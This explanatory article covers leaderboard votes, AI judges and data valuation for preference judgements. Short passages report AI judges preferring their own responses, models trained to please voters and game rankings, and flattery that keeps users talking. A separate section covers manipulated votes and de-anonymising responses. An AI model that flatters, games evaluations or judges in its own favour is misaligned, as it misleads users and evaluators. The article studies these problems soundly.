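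In the example with 10,000 votes, all 5,010 votes for A have the same effect, so we have no reason to think any particular 21 are worse than the rest. The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena are not unique either. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the models' names and the result, so another loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13B would have had the same influence whatever the user had asked.

Huang and colleagues showed the two pairs of responses to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's response as clearly better both times. They always showed GPT-4's response first, which may have favoured it. The judgement about the Python answer is easy to accept because the other response was incomplete. In the second case, a student who wanted creative ideas might sincerely have preferred a chatbot project to a memory allocator.

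Even if both votes were mistakes, deleting only these two would unfairly favor the runner-up, because the leader has probably lost some battles because of mistaken votes too. Deleting every surprising result would also distort the scores. A model that beats Vicuna 95% of the time should lose about five battles in 100. Without those losses, it would have a perfect record against Vicuna and its score would be too high.

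Votes together make a leaderboard much more accurate, even though deleting any single vote would usually leave the order unchanged. Suppose people prefer model A to model B 51% of the time. A has about a 58% chance of being ahead after 100 votes, 74% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000.

### Prompts that separate models

An operator can get more accuracy from each vote by choosing prompts on which the models differ. Suppose A and B are equally good on 90% of prompts, and people prefer A 60% of the time on the rest. Across all prompts, A wins 51% of the votes, and it takes about 10,000 votes for its expected lead to reach two standard errors. On only the prompts where the models differ, it takes about 100.

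Votes on the selected prompts only show which model people prefer on those prompts, though. If people preferred B 52% of the time on the ordinary prompts, B would win 50.8% of all votes even though A led on the selected ones. A leaderboard for everyday use therefore needs to keep the ordinary prompts or reweight the results to match their share.

Arena has a separate category for expert-level prompts and, in a post called *Studying the Frontier*, recommends it for telling the leading models apart. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out uninformative prompts and sending specialised ones to people with the right knowledge. They doubt that subjective topics such as poetry and film recommendations can meaningfully separate the top models. They also suggest asking voters how confident they are and giving confident votes more weight, which would help only if confident voters were right more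 often.

Arena has also changed its mix of prompts by converting some ordinary chats with one model into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began converting 10% of these chats in March 2026 and counting the votes in May. These battles tend to have longer, harder prompts and involve more coding. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, but the ranking now reflects a somewhat different set of tasks.

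Arena also funds research on making better use of its votes. According to its announcement, the first seven projects in its academic programme include one by the statistician Emmanuel Candès on statistically efficient ranking from pairwise human preferences, and one by Lihua Lei on whether the Bradley–Terry model is adequate when people have different preferences. Data valuation does not appear in any of the project titles.

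### Adjusting for style and position

Some votes reward a response's length or formatting more than its content. Arena's style-controlled leaderboards deal with this by adding features of the two responses to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only feature, the model becomes

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)$$

where $z$ is the difference in length and $\gamma$ measures how strongly length affects votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a log-odds advantage of 0.41. If A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of this, only 0.11 remains, and A would be expected to win about 53% of the time at equal length.

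Arena can estimate $\gamma$ because the difference in length between two models' responses varies from prompt to prompt. But the calculation can't show why people prefer longer answers. If the extra text contains useful detail, the adjustment removes credit the model deserves.

The same approach can correct for biases that have nothing to do with the responses. In battles that began as ordinary chats, Arena found that voters favoured the response on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias, so it could keep the votes and remove the estimated effects from the scores.

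Style adjustment doesn't measure whether a response is true, so in July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as human preference.

### Careless and planted votes

Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Random votes don't favour any model, so they mainly change the order of models that are already close. Manipulated votes can all favour the same model, and another study that Huang and colleagues cite found that a few hundred of them, in a dataset of 1.7 million votes, could significantly change the top ranks.

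A third group showed that an attacker can identify which model wrote an anonymous response. The group proposed defences such as requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote and detecting malicious votes. Three of the paper's co-authors, Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica, helped create Chatbot Arena.

Disagreement with the majority is a poor reason to exclude a voter, as it is with paid annotators. Signs of coordination between accounts are a safer reason.

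Developers can also benefit from chance without planting votes. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, measures each version's score with a standard error of 5 points, and publishes only the highest score. That score will on average be 7.7 points too high, which is more than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026. According to research that Huang and colleagues cite, private testing let large developers selectively report their best versions. New votes after release would gradually correct the score if Arena collected enough of them.

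A model might also rise on the leaderboard by being trained to please voters without becoming more useful. Arena's academic programme is funding Steven Wu and Andrew Ilyas to study whether cheap preference optimisation can game the rankings this way.

### Adding AI judges

AI judges can rate a new model before people have cast many votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval scores, which provide calibrated ratings on real tasks while human votes accumulate.

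One way to calibrate an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with human votes on a random sample. Suppose a judge picks A over B in 56% of 100,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 2,500 of these, it also picks A 56% of the time, but people pick A only 52% of the time. Subtracting the 4-point difference from the judge's overall result gives an estimate that people would pick A in 52% of all the comparisons.

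The correction removes the bias, but the gain in precision may be modest. The 2,500 human votes alone would give a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If the judge and the voters disagree on 20% of comparisons, combining their verdicts reduces the error to about 0.9, equivalent to having 22% more human votes. Giving the judge's verdicts the best weight would reduce it to 0.8. The operator would still need many human votes to compare two closely matched models.

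A judge may also favour responses it wrote. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026), Arena reports that language models choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. For example, if people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose them in 68%. The increase can't be the same for every model, because 70% more than 60% would exceed 100%.

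Human votes are a useful baseline for measuring self-preference in model judges, because a strong model's responses may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, which made it hard to separate bias from quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in the usual tests and estimates that addressing it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Older estimates of self-preference may therefore be unreliable.

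Hiding who wrote a response only partly reduces a model's preference for its own work. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this self-preference, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences between responses. They suggest that models can recognise their own work by more than its wording.

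A single correction for all models wouldn't remove this bias either, because a judge's errors can cancel out across models while its own model still ranks too high. The operator needs either enough human votes on each model to estimate the judge's error for that model, or judges that aren't ranked on the leaderboard.

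## How can one tell whether a value assigned to a judgement is right?

Nobody knows what each training judgement is really worth, so a developer who has valued 15,000 of them cannot check those values directly, as a leaderboard operator can check an AI judge against human votes. Researchers instead test valuation methods indirectly, mainly in five ways. One of them involves changing the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data.

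| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flip some labels on purpose and look for them | The scores detect errors of the planted kind | Whether they detect the errors annotators make |
| Remove the highest- or lowest-valued items and retrain | The removed group mattered | Which members of the group mattered |
| Compare the scores with true leave-one-out results | The scores predict the effect of removing one item | Whether this holds for models too large to retrain many times |
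| Train with another seed and value the data again | The scores are stable | Whether the stable scores are right |
| Ask people to recheck flagged items | Other people would have chosen differently | Whether the first annotator was wrong, and whether the label affected the model |

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers who plant errors in a dataset know which judgements are wrong, so they can check, without retraining the model, whether the assigned values identify them. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) proposes a noise detection rate for this reason, as a way to evaluate influence scores in language models with little computation. The paper also found that a model's middle attention layers often gave more reliable scores than its first layers, so values can depend on which layers' gradients are used.

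Natural errors are harder to find than deliberately flipped labels, because a developer doesn't know in advance which mistakes the annotators have made. A researcher who flips labels knows the rule behind the flips and can choose validation judgements that expose it. For example, Min and colleagues flipped labels towards long responses, then used judgements favouring short ones to look for the flipped labels.

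Random flips also fall on clear comparisons as often as on close ones, whereas annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close ones. Suppose a dataset has 500 clear comparisons with a margin of 4 and 500 close ones with a margin of 0.4. If a researcher flips 100 labels at random, about 50 of them will be on clear comparisons. A well-calibrated model would strongly contradict about 57 of the labels on clear comparisons, and 49 of those would be flips. Now suppose annotators make 100 mistakes, 10 on clear comparisons and 90 on close ones. The model would strongly contradict only 19 labels, nearly half of them correct, and would identify only 10 of the 100 mistakes. The other 90 would be hard to distinguish from the choices of the 40% of people who sincerely prefer the lower-scored response.

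Having people recheck labels tests the scores on naturally occurring errors. Min and colleagues' reviewers disagreed more often with the labels scored as most harmful than with randomly chosen ones. The difference was 34 percentage points for length and 22 for sycophancy. By a rough calculation, the 95% margins of error are 12 and 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. The scores therefore help predict which labels other people would reverse, but the reviewers' disagreements don't show how much any of the labels affected the reward model.

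Retraining measures only the combined effect of a group of items on the model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the pairs rated most helpful, and accuracy fell whether they had used influence scores or gradient similarity to choose them, even though the two selections had little overlap. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that any particular pair has the right score.

### Why one judgement's effect is hard to observe

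The most direct check on a single judgement's value would be to train the model with and without that judgement (true leave-one-out), but training runs on identical data rarely produce identical models. A new seed changes the order of the data and the starting values of any new parameters, which changes the validation loss.

Suppose the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, and removing one judgement from 15,000 changes it by 0.00007, as in the rhyme example. To detect that difference at two standard errors, a researcher would need about 41,000 runs with the judgement and 41,000 without it. At an hour per run, this would take one GPU more than nine years. Removing 1,000 such judgements would change the loss by about 0.07 if their effects added up, and one run with them and one without would be enough to detect that.

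Using the same seed for both runs doesn't solve the problem, because the judgement's effect may differ from one seed to another. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues showing that leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to randomness in retraining. So it makes sense to define a judgement's value as its average effect over many seeds.

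Agreement between seeds limits how accurate the scores can be. If the scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.5, neither set can correlate with the true values above about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). But high agreement doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, because a method that ranked pairs only by length would give the same ranking every time.

Shapley values have the same difficulty because each utility comes from a training run. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) cites the argument that noisy utilities can make Shapley rankings unstable. Tamine and colleagues' paper on large pools of sources notes that the Banzhaf value is more robust to such noise and points to recent work on confidence intervals for Data Shapley.

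The linear datamodeling score tests the values assigned to many items at once. Researchers train a model on each of, say, 100 random halves of the data and record its loss. They predict each loss by adding up the values of the items in that half. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Variation between seeds limits this test too. If each of 15,000 judgements raises or lowers the loss by about 0.00007, the choice of half makes the loss vary with a standard deviation of about 0.004, compared with 0.005 from the seed. Even perfect scores would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.65. Averaging ten runs for each half would raise the maximum to 0.94 but would take 1,000 runs. The test is also insensitive to a few badly wrong scores, because each one contributes so little to the total.

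### Are influence scores accurate in neural networks?

Koh and Liang used a model whose loss has a single minimum when they found a close match between predicted and actual changes. In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow neural networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

Bae and colleagues explained part of the problem in 2022. Developers rarely train neural networks to an exact minimum, and the usual fixes, such as damping, move the estimate away from the leave-one-out value. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which draws on their work, the formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this function describes how a trained model would change if training continued with a different weight on one item and a penalty for moving far from the model's current predictions and parameters. A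 score can therefore approximate this function accurately and still fail to predict what happens when a developer deletes the judgement and retrains from scratch.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the right training data. They chose a property of text, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"), and trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had presumably taught the first model those items, so a good method should rank them near the top. They trained each model with only one seed, so some of the differences between the two may be due to chance.

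Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each item, up to 86% had the target property in the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens when that property was a construction like "There are few cars". At most 30% did for reflexive pronouns, and at most 35% for facts, such as which city is a country's capital. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The results for facts were less convincing. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

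Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods in these tests. The score that Zhang and colleagues call exact influence is gradient similarity, so LossDiff's correlation with that score is not evidence that LossDiff predicts leave-one-out results. But Sindlinger and colleagues studied training from scratch, while preference pairs are used for fine-tuning. They cite a study of fine-tuning in which gradient similarity often did as well as a method that approximates the Hessian.

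### One dataset, several defensible values

Even a perfectly measured contribution depends on the definition of utility. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that there are usually several defensible definitions and that choosing a different one can change the values substantially. Semivalues are a family of rules that includes the leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values:

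$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Each rule takes a weighted average of what contributor $i$ adds to every group $S$ of other contributors. The weights depend only on the size of the group, are never negative and add up to 1 over all groups. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest group, Shapley gives each group size the same total weight, and Banzhaf gives every group the same weight.

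In the earlier example with three annotators, adding A's judgements raises accuracy by 10 points when the dataset is empty, by 8 when it contains only C's judgements, and by 0 when it includes B's. A's Shapley value averages these gains within each group size and then across the sizes, which gives $(10 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4.67$. A's Banzhaf value averages them over all four groups at once, which gives $(10 + 0 + 8 + 0)/4 = 4.5$.

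The Shapley and Banzhaf values require a utility for every group, even though the developer intended to train only on all the data. Diehl and Wilson identify three choices that this requirement leaves open.

One choice an analyst must make is how to treat groups too small to train a sensible model. A standard regression with 100 variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so an analyst might switch to another method or count such groups as worthless. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores groups of fewer than five items by default. In the annotator example, suppose the developer decides that one annotator's judgements can't train a usable reward model on their own, and so assigns each single annotator a utility of 50%. C's Shapley value rises from 6.67 to 7.33, while A's and B's each fall from 4.67 to 4.33. At $3,000 per point, C earns an extra $2,000,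 although the final reward model is the same.

Another choice is the scale of the score. If one contributor lowers the mean squared error from 16 to 9 and the next lowers it from 9 to 4, their gains are 7 and 5. Measured by the square root of the same error, both gains are 1, even though the two scales always rank models in the same order. The last choice is how to weigh false positives against false negatives when nobody knows exactly how much harm each does.

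Diehl and Wilson tested these choices on three classification and two regression tasks, using simple models and no preference data. On a credit dataset, changing the rule for small groups could raise the median data point's payment by about five times the average payment. If a developer dropped the lowest-valued 10% of a dataset, the choice of utility determined whether 2–5% of all data points were kept. Leave-one-out was unaffected by the rule for small groups, and its ranking did not depend on the scale of the score.

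An evaluator could exploit this freedom to favour particular contributors. They can try different minimum group sizes without training more models, by reusing the utilities they have already calculated. Contributors who receive only the final values would find this hard to detect, since each option looks reasonable by itself.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) independently found the same sensitivity in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*. They valued the data points in each of eight datasets using two common measures of a classifier, accuracy and F1 score, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones). For Shapley values, the correlation ranged from 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset to −0.47 on a credit dataset. Banzhaf values were more stable on seven of the eight datasets, including the credit dataset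 (0.87), but less stable on the eighth.

They respond by measuring how far the utility can change before the ranking does. Suppose one judgement is worth 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another is worth 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. If helpfulness has weight $\nu$ and harmlessness has weight $1-\nu$, the first judgement is worth $1 + 2\nu$ overall and the second $2 - \nu$, so the first ranks higher when $\nu$ is above one third. This calculation doesn't determine the right weight, but a developer who considers any weight between 0.5 and 0.8 reasonable can rely on the ranking. A developer who is unsure whether the weight should be 0.2 or 0.5 can't, because those weights rank the judgements differently.

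Accurate Shapley values may also be a poor guide to which data to keep. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) shows that very different utility functions can produce the same values. Suppose a dataset contains two identical judgements about length and two identical ones about rhyme, and both topics are equally useful. All four have the same Shapley value, but a developer who can keep only two should keep one on each topic.

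### Who chooses the validation set?

Preference data also requires choosing which people's judgements make up the validation set that defines value. If those judgements are careless or unrepresentative, the values will reflect those flaws, and no calculation based on the same validation set can reveal them.

Random errors are less serious. If a share $\varepsilon$ of validation labels flip at random, a reward model's accuracy $a$ becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$. All differences in accuracy shrink by the same factor, so the order of the Shapley values stays the same. With 20% of labels flipped, the three annotators' total contribution falls from 16 points to 9.6, and their pay falls from $48,000 to $28,800, although their work hasn't changed. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found a related effect in simple classifiers. When they added noise to the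 validation inputs, the Shapley values moved towards zero and fewer were positive.

A preference shared by the people who supply the validation judgements does more damage because it can change a value's sign, as it did for the dissenting judgement in the rhyme example.

Expert validation judgements work best when expertise can settle the question, such as whether a program is correct. But Zheng and colleagues found that experts also disagree with one another. Experts may also want more detail than the product's users do.

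A developer could use several validation sets, each from a different group of people, to see which judgements help some users and harm others. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group. Each set would also be smaller than a pooled one, so the values measured with it would be less precise.

Later outcomes, such as whether a user's code ran or a customer had to ask again, don't depend on an annotator's opinion of a response. But many judgements and design decisions contribute to such outcomes, so tracing an outcome back to a single judgement would be even harder than measuring a leave-one-out effect. Some outcomes are also poor targets. For example, people might spend longer talking to a model because it flatters them.

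A developer can also state the purpose of the valuation in advance, including whose preferences the validation set represents and how to calculate utility. This would stop an evaluator from choosing the definition of utility after seeing who benefits. Diehl and Wilson suggest agreed specifications, records of how the utility was chosen, or standards for particular fields. These would let others inspect the choice, but people could still disagree about whether the purpose was good.

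Min and colleagues suggest automating the selection of validation judgements, because recent AI models can classify responses by many criteria. This would save work, but someone would still have to choose the criteria.

### How much of the evidence comes from people?

Much of the research on valuing preference judgements doesn't use human judgements. The table compares six of the main studies.

| Study | Source of labels | Who or what judged the outcome | Uncertainty reported |
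|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | People, with some labels flipped | Planted flips and four human reviewers | Main results are single figures |
| Fein and Aranguiz-Dias | People | Held-out human choices | 95% intervals |
| Gleave and Irving | People | Held-out human choices | Significance of the gain |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI | AI judge | Agreement with influence scores is a single figure |
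| Tamine and colleagues, on nine data sources | AI | Three reward models | Variation between repeated runs, for the calculated gaps |
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI | Benchmarks | A threshold for significant differences |

The labels Zhang and colleagues used came from an AI model, so differences in taste between human annotators can't explain the poor results from pairs with extreme influence. Yet they describe preference pairs as data that people annotate, and partly attribute those results to annotators' subjectivity.

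Other studies, such as those by Deng and colleagues and by Yeh and Li, included human labels but relied on AI judges. They show whether selecting or cleaning human judgements produces responses that another model prefers, but people may prefer different responses.

Only the first three studies in the table used people for both the labels and the evaluation. Neither Fein and Aranguiz-Dias nor Gleave and Irving found a significant gain, and Min and colleagues tested label correction only on data with planted errors.
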